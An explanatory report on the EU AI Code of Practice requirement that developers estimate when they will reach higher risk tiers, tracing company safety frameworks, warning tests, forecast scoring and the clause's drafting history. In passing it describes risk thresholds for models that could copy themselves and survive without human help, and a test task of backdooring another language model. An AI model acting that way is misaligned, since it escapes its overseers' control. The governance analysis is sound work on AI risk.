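# Requirements that AI developers report when they expect to reach higher risk tiers

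## Risk tiers and what a timing estimate is

A risk tier is a level of danger, usually defined by what a model can do, at which the developer must have stated safeguards in place. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has already reached. Independent experts wrote the voluntary Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as one way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

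A timing estimate is an unusual thing to ask of a company because it concerns a product that does not exist yet, and the company has a large say in when that product will exist. The estimate could provide a real early warning, or it could be a compliance formality that is written once and then ignored.

### Tiers, thresholds and safety frameworks

Northgate, an invented developer, sorts its models into three tiers by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its estimates below are also invented. A Tier 1 model can explain and reuse attacks that are already public. A Tier 2 model can find an unknown flaw in a badly maintained system and write a working attack on it without human help. A Tier 3 model can do the same to well-defended software, such as an up-to-date web browser. Northgate needs a measurable line between each tier and the next, called a capability threshold. For example, a model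 reaches Tier 3 when it breaks into at least 5 of 20 well-defended test programs on its own.

The safeguards get stronger at higher tiers. For Tier 2, Northgate promises to filter out requests for attack code and to monitor for misuse. For Tier 3, it promises to give access only to customers it has vetted, and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) against much better-equipped intruders. Northgate sets out its tiers, tests and promises in its safety framework, which the Code calls a "Safety and Security Framework". The timing estimate goes in the same document. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a sample framework with the heading "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in the part on risk assessment, just before the part on safeguards.

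Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that tiers force a company to define in advance which levels of risk are unacceptable and to commit to a response. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a company with fixed criteria cannot adjust its tolerance for risk just before a launch. That is a little optimistic, because signatories may revise their frameworks as long as they log what they changed, why and when.

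Each company defines its own tiers. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code's text, lists three conditions: the tiers must be based on model capabilities (a company may add other measures), they must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model being assessed. A signatory therefore always has a higher tier to forecast. If Northgate's best model reaches Tier 3, its highest tier, Northgate has to define a Tier 4.

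Tiers can also be based on expected harm instead of capabilities. Caputo and colleagues would prefer this where harm can be quantified, as in the nuclear and aviation industries, so that each tier represents a specific probability of a specific amount of damage. They acknowledge that capability tests are simpler to run, but these tests can miss the risks of a model with very uneven abilities, and they establish only a lower bound on what a model can do.

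Capability tiers, though, make it easier to estimate a date. Northgate can test whether its model breaks into 5 of 20 programs, but not how much damage criminals would do with it. Forecasting when that damage will pass some level would mean guessing about criminals and defenders as well as about AI. Dates for capability tiers can still be wrong. If a test shows only a lower bound on a model's capability, the model may cross a threshold some months before anybody records it.

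Dates from two companies may also describe different events, since one company's third tier may be another's second. In the opinion piece *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that the regulator has to base enforcement on definitions that the providers partly set themselves and that are hard to compare.

### Who has to make an estimate

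The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, and can use the same notice to argue that the model does not belong in the class.

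In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs who led the drafting of the chapter said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. They also warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 line within a few years.

Some companies in the class have not signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 are small firms for which that chapter has no practical effect. Meta is not on the list, and announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

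Meta still has to obey the Act. CSET lists four duties for this class of model: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the models. Forecasting is not among them. A company that has not signed the Code can try to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means, so only signatories have explicitly undertaken to estimate dates.

Signatories must assess at least four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must also define tiers for each of the four, so a signatory must give at least four estimates.

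The estimates go to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. A forecast of when a company will have its next big jump in capability is close to a product roadmap, so it is an obvious candidate for removal.

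### Why anyone would want a date

Testing every model and switching on the right safeguards as soon as one crosses a threshold can replace forecasting only if those safeguards already exist. Vetting customers takes staff and procedures, and protecting weights from a serious intruder may mean rebuilding networks and changing who can enter a data centre. Tests also take time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and suggests a public call of the same length to find outside evaluators. A company that does one after the other would spend at least eight weeks on these steps before building any safeguards.

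Security is probably the clearest case. Signatories have to name the attackers they defend against, taking into account the "current and expected" capabilities of their models. The baseline outside attacker in the Code is a group about as strong as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros. If Northgate expects to have a model that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, it must plan for a far stronger opponent, and it matters a great deal whether it has three months or two years to prepare. Caputo and colleagues want developers to forecast even earlier, by assigning a tier from estimated capabilities before the main training run begins.

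People outside the company also need time to prepare. With enough warning, software vendors can fix flaws before a Tier 3 model can find them, and a regulator can hire people who understand the tests. For these readers, a timing estimate is useful mostly because it gives them lead time, the interval between a warning and the date a model reaches the tier. The chairs of the chapter thought the AI Office was badly placed to produce its own warnings. Their July 2025 statement said that nobody there had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development and thinking about what it meant for the Office's work.

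However, reporting a date can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and a date that is too late may be worse than none if others plan around it.

### The forms an estimate can take

Suppose that Northgate has a Tier 2 model today. It could say when it expects to reach Tier 3 in four ways.

| Form | Invented example | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A date | "We expect our first Tier 3 model in September 2027." | How sure Northgate is |
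| A range | "We expect it between April 2027 and March 2028." | The chance that the true date falls outside the range |
| A probability distribution | "We put the chance at 10% by the end of March 2027, 35% by the end of September 2027 and 70% by the end of March 2028." | The reasons behind the numbers |
| A refusal to exclude it | "We cannot rule out that our next model will reach Tier 3." | Any probability, and any date |

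The Code explicitly allows ranges and distributions. A range is better than a date only if it comes with a confidence level, since "between April 2027 and March 2028" could mean that Northgate is half sure or nearly certain. The range also has to be narrow enough to be useful. "Between next month and 2035" will almost certainly turn out to be true because it excludes so little.

"We cannot rule it out" is the hardest of the four to judge, because it is consistent with both a 2% chance and a 90% chance, and no later event could show that it was wrong. Still, if Northgate says this about a particular model and then applies its Tier 3 safeguards to that model as a precaution, the statement has served some of the purpose of a forecast, though it predicts little.

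### Five tests of an informative estimate

An estimate is pro forma if it meets the wording of a rule but would not change what a reader expects. An informative estimate passes five tests.

1. **It names a checkable event.** "We will have a model that breaks into at least 5 of 20 well-defended test programs" describes something that either happens or does not. "Cyber risk will become significant" does not.
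2. **It gives a range or a probability.** A single date hides the uncertainty, and it will nearly always be wrong by some margin.
3. **It gives its reasons.** Northgate might explain that its next training run ends in spring and that its models' success rate on the test programs has doubled each year. A reader who thinks that the doubling will stop then knows which way to move the date.
4. **It can be scored later.** This takes a deadline, a dated copy of the estimate and a developer that discloses whether the event happened. If Northgate redefines Tier 3 halfway through, nobody can score the old estimate unless Northgate also tests its models against the old definition.
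5. **It arrives before the decision it should inform.** If Northgate announces on launch day that it expected a Tier 3 model, the announcement comes too late for anyone to build a safeguard.

An estimate can pass all five tests and still turn out badly wrong. Passing them shows that a reader could learn something from the estimate, including, in time, how far to trust the next one.

### Scoring a forecast

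The usual tool for scoring a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that Northgate states an 80% chance of having a Tier 3 model by the end of 2027:

- If it has one by then, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it does not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

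Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

The score also rewards honesty. If Northgate believes the chance is *q* but publishes *p*, the score it should expect is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Northgate can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when it publishes what it believes. A company that believes 40% but publishes 10%, perhaps to avoid alarming anyone, should expect a score of 0.33 instead of the 0.24 it would expect if it published 40%.

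A distribution gets one score for each deadline. If the Tier 3 model arrives in December 2027, it misses the first two deadlines in the table and meets the third. The 10%, 35% and 70% estimates then score 0.01, 0.1225 and 0.09, an average of about 0.07.

One score proves little about forecasting skill, because events with a 20% chance do happen. Telling skill from luck takes a series of forecasts, and a company with four risks and occasional updates will accumulate them slowly. Northgate also influences the outcomes it forecasts. If it postpones a training run, a sensible forecast will score badly for reasons unrelated to Northgate's understanding of AI. The Code makes some allowance for this, since signatories and the AI Office are to treat information about future developments as subject to change.

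An estimate can score well without being useful. If an outsider using only public information could also have scored 0.07, Northgate's estimate was accurate but the AI Office learned nothing from it.

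## Forecasting promises in company frameworks, 2023–2024

AI companies were making promises about forecasting almost two years before the Code of Practice appeared. Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ARC Evals, now METR, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Anthropic published a substantial rewrite of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), that October.

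Newer versions have since replaced all of these texts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) moved to version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025 and has revised it again since, and OpenAI replaced its beta in April 2025.

### Forecasts, warning tests and testing schedules

A forecast is a claim about the future, such as how likely the next model is to reach a higher tier. A warning test is one a model should pass before it reaches the capability threshold, so a pass means the threshold is getting close. A testing schedule sets how often the developer runs its tests, based on either elapsed time or growth in computing power.

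Northgate, whose Tier 3 starts at 5 of 20 programs, could promise to treat 2 of 20 as a warning and to run the test every three months. It could keep both promises for years without anyone asking when a model will reach 5.

All three companies tied their schedules to "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as the amount of computation. A new method that makes a model as good as one trained the old way with four times the computation counts as a 4x increase, even if the company uses no extra chips.

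| Framework | Forecast | Warning test | Testing schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Internal, before each training run | Triggers about 6x in effective compute before the danger level | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Continuing, for advisers, leadership and board | No fixed margin | As often as needed, including after any increase of more than 2x |
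| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Future work | Triggers at least 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning, before the threshold | Aim of every 6x, and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Informal, about the next round of test results | No fixed margin | Every 4x, or after 6 months of accumulated improvements |

### Why a warning test can stand in for a date

Anthropic explained the reasoning most fully in 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed Claude 2, its current model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until it had the security to protect it from theft. But a company can pass a threshold before its tests detect it, because it trains models in large steps and serious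 tests take time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger early, aiming for a gap of 6x in effective compute between the trigger and ASL-3, and promised to run them after every 4x increase.

Suppose, in invented units, that the danger begins at an effective compute of 600, so the warning test triggers at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99, sees no warning, and does not test again until 396. The second test triggers while the model is still about 1.5x short of the danger, which gives the testers some room to finish while training continues.

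Google DeepMind used the same idea with less room for error. It calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and its "early warning evaluations" had to flag any CCL that a model might reach before the next round of tests. But the minimum margin and the interval between tests were both 6x. In the same units, a model could go from 99 to 594 between tests and be just below the threshold at the second one. To have time to react, Google DeepMind would need to make its tests trigger earlier than the minimum margin requires.

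A margin in effective compute converts into time if one knows how fast effective compute grows. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic put the average growth from 2018 to early 2024 at roughly 35x a year. It got there by multiplying the growth in computing power (4.2x), the gains from better algorithms (2.8x) and, as an informal guess, the gains from techniques applied after the main training run (3x). If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a margin of *m* lasts ln *m* / ln *g* years:

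- A 6x margin lasts ln 6 / ln 35 ≈ 0.50 years, or about six months.
- The worst-case margin of 1.5x lasts about 0.11 years, or six weeks.

Without the informal 3x, growth is about 12x a year and the full margin lasts nearly nine months. A triggered warning therefore means that, at the historical pace, the next tier is roughly six weeks to six months away.

Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready. A developer that is really willing to pause does not need to know in advance when the warning will come, which is a more basic reason why a company might do without dates.

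The argument is weaker for safeguards that take a long time to build. Anthropic guessed in 2023 that securing models at ASL-4, the level after next, would probably take "multiple years of advance planning". Six months of warning would cover only a small part of that, and the company would have to pause for the rest. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but a decent forecast made two or three years earlier would cost much less.

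Outsiders also learn little about timing from a warning test. Someone at Anthropic knows when the next large training run starts and can convert the 6x figure into a calendar month, but a regulator who hears only that a model has triggered the test has to guess the date.

Tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, so Anthropic tried to make its warning easy to trigger. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks that would take a human expert roughly 2 to 8 hours each, such as adding a backdoor to another language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the warning triggered if it passed at least half of the tasks. This is fairly strict, since a model with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass a task about two times in three. The warning can still fail, because a margin measured in compute assumes that dangerous abilities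 grow along with compute, and a sudden jump between two tests could use up the entire margin.

### What the companies promised to forecast

Anthropic's 2023 policy also promised forecasts. Before each training run, the company would internally forecast its models' capabilities, including the likelihood of reaching the next ASL. This design is good in some ways, because the forecast gives the likelihood of a specific event before the company decides whether to train. But it covers only one model and gives no date. Anthropic added that the forecasts were "not hard commitments" and were meant only to inform people such as its executives and board. People outside the company would not be able to score them.

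OpenAI's forecasting promises went furthest. Its beta framework had four risk levels, from "low" to "critical", in each of four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI promised to forecast how these risks would develop "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". The Preparedness team, which ran the framework day to day, would study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, forecast changes in risk levels, and send a monthly report to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and the board.

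At OpenAI, a forecast could also trigger the rules on security, deployment and further development, which applied if the company had reached a given risk level or expected to reach it. In one of OpenAI's example scenarios, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting a model, updates its scaling estimates, and projects that cyber risk will hit "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. The advisory group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI stops work on that model until safeguards are in place. The rules themselves were milder than the scenario, because a forecast only started the preparation, and the safeguards did not have to be in place until a model actually reached the level.

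However, OpenAI did not say how it would make its forecasts, and in December 2023 it had little to base them on. The tests in the beta were illustrations, with placeholders such as "X%" in place of results, and it is hard to forecast when a model will reach "high" without a settled way to tell whether it has. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the document "clearly underspecified" and pointed to these tests.

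Google DeepMind promised the least. It listed forecasting under future work and said it intended to "take steps to forecast the arrival of CCLs to inform our preparations".

Two of the companies published something like a timing estimate, almost in passing. Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that its ASL-3 requirements may "become relevant in the next year or two". Google DeepMind aimed to have its framework working by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize", and Google DeepMind (2024) said in the announcement that the risks were beyond the reach of models at the time. Anthropic's remark is more useful because it gives an end to the period, but "may" makes it nearly impossible for the remark to be wrong. Google DeepMind's remark implies only that it did not expect the risks until some unstated time after early 2025.

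Google DeepMind's researchers seem to have gone further than its framework did. The company's 2024 study *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* reportedly includes outside forecasters' estimates of when models would pass its tests. These estimates have two advantages over the promises in the frameworks. People can check whether a model has passed a specific test, and outside forecasters have less to gain than the developer from predicting a late date. But a model can pass a research test without having reached a company's threshold, so someone still has to argue that passing the test is evidence about the threshold.

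### Anthropic's 2024 revision

In October 2024, after a year's experience with its promises, Anthropic loosened several of them. It lengthened the time-based testing interval from three months to six, because quarterly testing had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also dropped the 6x margin, on the grounds that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for anyone to predict confidently how large the margin should be. That admission undercuts the conversion from margins to months, because a six-month warning is only as reliable as the 6x margin it is based on.

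Anthropic would have to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on a fixed margin. If it could not make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected that it might spend a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold but that it could not confidently rule out as having reached one.

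Anthropic also dropped its promise to estimate, before a training run, the likelihood of reaching the next ASL. Instead, it would make "informal forecasts" during testing of how much further training and better techniques would improve the results by the next full round of tests. These forecasts cover a much shorter period and concern test scores instead of risk tiers, but they are easy to check against the next round's results. Anthropic hoped to improve them until people could rely on them for judgments about risk, which implies that they were not yet reliable enough in 2024.

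One of the new thresholds, for AI systems that speed up AI research, allowed for a forecast. Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed it if the company observed or projected two average years of growth in effective compute within a single year, for the world's most capable model. At 35x a year, two years of growth is 35² = 1,225x, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x. A projection alone could therefore be enough to require stronger safeguards.

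### The Seoul commitments

Governments had an opportunity to ask for dates at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to assess whether their models had crossed them, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach".

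That phrase is the closest the commitments come to addressing timing, but it refers to how far a model is from a threshold. If Northgate's threshold is breaking into 5 of 20 programs and its best model breaks into 4, Northgate knows the model is close, but it could still take a month or two years to get there. The commitments did not require any company to estimate how long that would take. A company could satisfy this commitment with a warning test and a schedule for running it.

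The signatories also agreed to share details that were too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. A government could have received a forecast this way if a company had made one. The companies' own plans for informing governments focused on what a model had already done. Anthropic promised in its 2024 policy to notify a US government body if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2, which would give the government no advance warning. Google DeepMind was exploring ways to alert outside bodies when a model triggered its early warning tests. Those alerts would have come before the model reached the threshold, but the company had not yet committed to them.

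In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. They concluded that the frameworks might work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a means for outsiders to hold them to account. The scores cover far more than forecasting, but the conclusion fits the forecasting promises of 2023 and 2024 well, because the forecasts would have been read by the companies' own executives, advisers and directors.

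## The EU provision, from first draft to final text

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its promise to estimate how likely its next model was to reach a higher risk level. A month later, the experts drafting the EU's Code of Practice proposed that signatories estimate when they would develop dangerous models and let a regulator see the estimates. The drafters then rewrote this requirement three times. The version signatories follow today requires better reasons than the earliest drafts did, but it covers less of the future than any of them.

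The drafters published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They received 354 survey responses on the first draft and 336 on the second (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Model providers could also argue their case in workshops with the chairs. After the third draft, the European Commission again offered providers dedicated workshops, and the chairs planned to invite civil society groups and downstream companies to others. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May.

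| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Sub-Measure 9.4 | Measure 4.4 | Measure II.1.3 | Measure 1.1(2)(c) |
| Event to forecast | A model triggers a risk indicator | A model reaches a risk tier | A model has the capabilities on which a tier depends | A model exceeds the highest tier reached so far |
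| Coverage | Every indicator | Every tier not yet reached | Every capability-based tier that no model on the market has reached | One step up for each risk |
| Standard | Best effort | Best effort | Best efforts and state-of-the-art methods | What the company "reasonably foresees" |
| Form | Open | Ranges or distributions allowed | Numbers where possible | Ranges or distributions allowed |
| Explanation | None | Uncertainty | Assumptions, justifications and uncertainty | Justifications, including assumptions and uncertainties |
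| Milestones on the way | None | Required | None in this measure | None |
| Follow-up | None specific to the estimates | Indicator with a 100% target | Refine and validate over time | General duty to keep the framework up to date |

### From indicators to tiers

The drafters had not settled what risk tiers should look like in the first draft, and they asked respondents whether a consensus was forming. They attached the timing estimate to something smaller, which they called a systemic risk indicator. A provider would list the capabilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous, choose an indicator for each, and give "best effort estimates of timelines" for when it expected to develop a model that triggered the indicators.

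An indicator could be much closer to a warning test than to a tier. Northgate, whose Tier 3 starts when a model breaks into 5 of 20 well-defended programs, might have chosen 2 of 20 as its indicator. Its estimate would then have given the date of the warning but not the date when the stronger safeguards would become necessary. The first draft also had no rules on the form of an estimate or the reasons for it, so Northgate could have written "2026" with no explanation.

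Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) applied the timing estimate to risk tiers instead of indicators. Some respondents had found the scope and structure of the safety framework unclear, so the drafters gathered requirements from different parts of the Code into one commitment and tried to clarify the role of the tiers. That explains why the estimate moved to a different part of the Code, but the drafters gave no separate reason for the change from indicators to tiers. Safeguards depend on tiers, so a company has to forecast tiers anyway to know when its safeguards must be ready.

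The second draft would have required a signatory to estimate when it would reach each tier it had not yet reached. It listed five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, which is not one of the four compulsory risks in the final text. If Northgate has three tiers for each risk, and its best model is at Tier 2 for cyber offence and Tier 1 for everything else, it would have had to give nine estimates under the second draft, one for cyber offence and two for each of the other four risks. The final text requires four.

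The second draft also required "intermediary milestones", such as changes in a quantitative indicator that the company expected to see before a model reached a tier. Northgate might have written that it expected a model to break into 2 of 20 programs by the end of 2025 and 5 of 20 by late 2027. The milestone makes the forecast much more useful because it shows how Northgate expects its models to progress toward Tier 3 and gives readers a first check on its reasoning two years before the Tier 3 date.

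The drafters proposed a "key performance indicator" for adherence, the percentage of unreached tiers that had an estimate, with a target of 100%. This would have revealed when a company skipped a tier, but a company could have scored 100% by guessing for every tier. The drafters described their indicators as preliminary and invited feedback.

The level of detail in a Model Report, which a company gives the AI Office for each model, would also have been proportionate to the highest tier that the company expected the model to reach. A company that expected a low tier could therefore have written a shorter report. This would have been a small incentive to forecast low tiers, and the Code's final text does not have it.

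### The third draft

The third draft had the strictest wording. Its Safety and Security section (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) would have required "best efforts and state-of-the-art methods" and numerical estimates where possible. Companies would have had to state their assumptions, justify their timelines, and describe any uncertainty and the reasons for it. The stated purpose of the estimates was to help companies prepare their safeguards.

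A neighbouring measure would have required signatories to refine and validate their estimates in later versions of the framework, for example by comparing them with historical trends or similar estimates. If Northgate replaced last year's date with a new one, it would also have had to assess how accurate the old date had been. This is close to the scoring that lets readers decide how far to trust a forecaster.

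The drafters narrowed the requirement so that companies would have to forecast only the capabilities on which a tier depended. They cited stakeholders' comments that outcomes such as widespread economic damage were harder to predict than capabilities.

The third draft still let companies define tiers by harmful outcomes or expected harm. A company that defined all its tiers this way might have had nothing to forecast. The drafters closed this gap in July by requiring companies to define every tier in terms of model capabilities, with other measures allowed only as additions.

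The drafters also abandoned the idea of a fixed scale of tiers that is comparable across companies, because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently. As a result, the AI Office cannot directly compare the dates by which two companies expect to reach higher tiers.

The drafters removed the key performance indicators from the entire Code. Oliver and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. For several measures on model evaluation, the drafters added that the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means scoring well on an indicator without achieving its purpose. They did not say this about the forecasting indicator specifically, but the same criticism applies, because counting estimates rewards a company for having them, however bad they are.

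The third draft also dropped milestones from the forecasting measure, this time without an explanation, but kept something similar elsewhere. For the main types of risk, companies were to use best efforts to track their progress towards each tier with quantitative indicators, so that they could spot early-warning signs. During training, they were to assess their models at set points, such as every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute. Each time, they would ask whether the model could reasonably be expected to reach a tier without adequate safeguards before the next assessment. Anthropic had described this warning-test method in 2023. The third draft therefore combined warning tests with dates, and a company could have used the test results to correct its dates.

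The drafters' notes are the best record of what companies and civil society thought of the forecasting requirement. Public comments on the surrounding measures were partly favourable. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, responded to the third draft in *EU AI Act*, praising the neighbouring measure on risk acceptance criteria for making release decisions more transparent.

### What changed in July 2025

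The final clause is part of the measure that lists the contents of a safety framework. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues limited the requirement to the next tier up, where earlier it had covered every unreached tier. They also removed the requirement to give numbers where possible, the instruction to refine and validate old estimates, and the statement of purpose.

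They did not explain any of these changes individually. The closest thing to an explanation is the chairs' general remark, in the statement published with *AI Act Documents*, that the chapter had "required making difficult trade-offs and dealing with challenging legal constraints". It isn't clear whether narrowing the forecast was one of those trade-offs.

There is a reasonable case for forecasting only the next tier. Estimates for tiers two or three steps away are mostly guesswork, and companies often redefine distant tiers before they reach them. A company may also think more carefully if it has to defend one date per risk instead of filling in nine.

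But the safeguards that take longest to build tend to belong to the distant tiers. The third draft gave the example of a tier for models that could fully automate cyberattacks at the scale of a state's hacking organisation. Before any model reached that tier, the company would need to protect its weights to SL4, a high level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. The drafters noted that safeguards of this standard did not exist yet and were still being researched. A company two steps below that tier no longer has to estimate when it will get there, although it may need to start work on security now.

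The final text improves on the third draft by counting all of a company's existing models when measuring its progress, rather than only those "already available on the market". Suppose that Northgate had finished a Tier 3 model in August and kept it for internal use. Under the third draft, it would still have had to estimate when it would first develop a Tier 3 model, though it already had one. The final text would require it to estimate when it would reach Tier 4 instead.

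### Reading the final clause

The clause applies to each systemic risk for which a signatory has defined tiers. These always include the four compulsory risks. If a signatory identifies another risk and finds tiers unsuitable for it, the signatory may use other criteria to decide what is acceptable and doesn't have to make an estimate for that risk.

For each risk with tiers, the company gives estimates of when it can "reasonably foresee" having a more dangerous model. The first two drafts said "expect", which describes only what the company believes, while what it can reasonably foresee depends on the evidence it has. If Northgate's test scores double every year and its framework puts Tier 3 ten years away, the AI Office can point to the scores and call the estimate unreasonable, without having to prove that anybody at Northgate privately disagreed with the date.

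The same phrase doesn't specify how likely an event must be. A company might apply it to an event with a 10% chance of happening, or only to events that are more likely than not. Under the distribution it gave earlier, Northgate could defend reporting March 2027, when it puts the chance at 10%, as the earliest date it can reasonably foresee, or December 2027, when the odds are roughly even. If two companies have identical expectations but one reports its early date and the other its middle date, the regulator might conclude that the first is nine months ahead.

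A company might also argue that it has no date to give because it does not foresee a more dangerous model. That could be an honest answer from a small signatory with no plans to train larger models. Northgate would find that answer much harder to defend because its next training run is already scheduled.

The estimate concerns when the company "will have a model" above its current highest tier, whether or not it launches that model, so it covers models that only the company's own staff use. This matters particularly for security, because an intruder can steal the weights of an unreleased model. A company's existing model can also become more dangerous without a new training run. Samwald and colleagues recognise elsewhere that extra training, additional tools or more computing power during use can materially change what a model can do. A full estimate would have to allow for Northgate's current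 model reaching Tier 3 once somebody gives it better hacking tools.

The phrase "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier" could mean going past the start of that tier or reaching the next one. Suppose that Northgate's Tier 2 begins at one successful attack on a badly maintained system. A model that manages ten such attacks is well past the start of Tier 2 but nowhere near Tier 3. It seems clear that the drafters meant the next tier, because safeguards change at each tier and signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its objective to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company could avoid the ambiguity by naming the next tier explicitly.

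Estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The word "may" also allows a single date. The provision probably does not allow "we cannot rule out that our next model will reach Tier 3", because that sentence contains no timeline. The third draft would have required quantitative terms where possible, so a company that already had a probability distribution could hardly have published "in the medium term" instead. The final text gives such a company a slightly better argument for using the vaguer phrase.

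Companies may also take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates "produced with other providers". An aggregate forecast combines several developers' or experts' estimates into one. In March, the drafters had suggested that industry groups could organise these joint efforts, which might have let companies contribute estimates without showing them to competitors. The final text does not mention industry groups. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the Commission's Signatory Taskforce has since discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view.

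The clause allows companies to take an aggregate into account, but it still requires them to estimate when they themselves will have the model. An aggregate can mislead if it estimates something else, such as when the first company in the industry will have one. Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of a Tier 3 model by the end of March 2027. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. (The real figure would be lower, since companies use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together.) An industry forecast of "67% by March" would be useful to a government preparing for the first such model, but if Northgate copied it into its own framework, it would overstate its own chance more than threefold.

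Finally, a signatory "will" support its estimates with justifications, including the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. This is the firmest part of the clause, because signatories must justify their estimates but can choose what form the estimates take. However, the drafters set no minimum length or method, so a justification could be a page of extrapolated test scores or a sentence about expert judgment.

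### When the AI Office receives an estimate, and how it ages

A signatory must confirm its framework, including its estimates, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before that model goes on the market. A framework is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. Since the notification is due within two weeks of the model crossing the law's threshold for training compute, the AI Office should receive a new entrant's first estimate within about seven weeks of the crossing, when the model may still be in training.

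The timing is less tight for later models because the company already has a framework. Under the final text, signatories must keep the information in it up to date and assess the framework at least every 12 months. They must assess it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy has been or will be materially undermined, for instance because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. Each assessment takes into account how the company expects to develop its models over the following 12 months. An estimate could be almost a year old when the AI Office reads it, unless the company has had a reason to revisit it.

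A vague estimate is also easier to keep up to date. New test results might force Northgate to revise an estimate of "September 2027", but they are unlikely to contradict "between 2027 and 2031".

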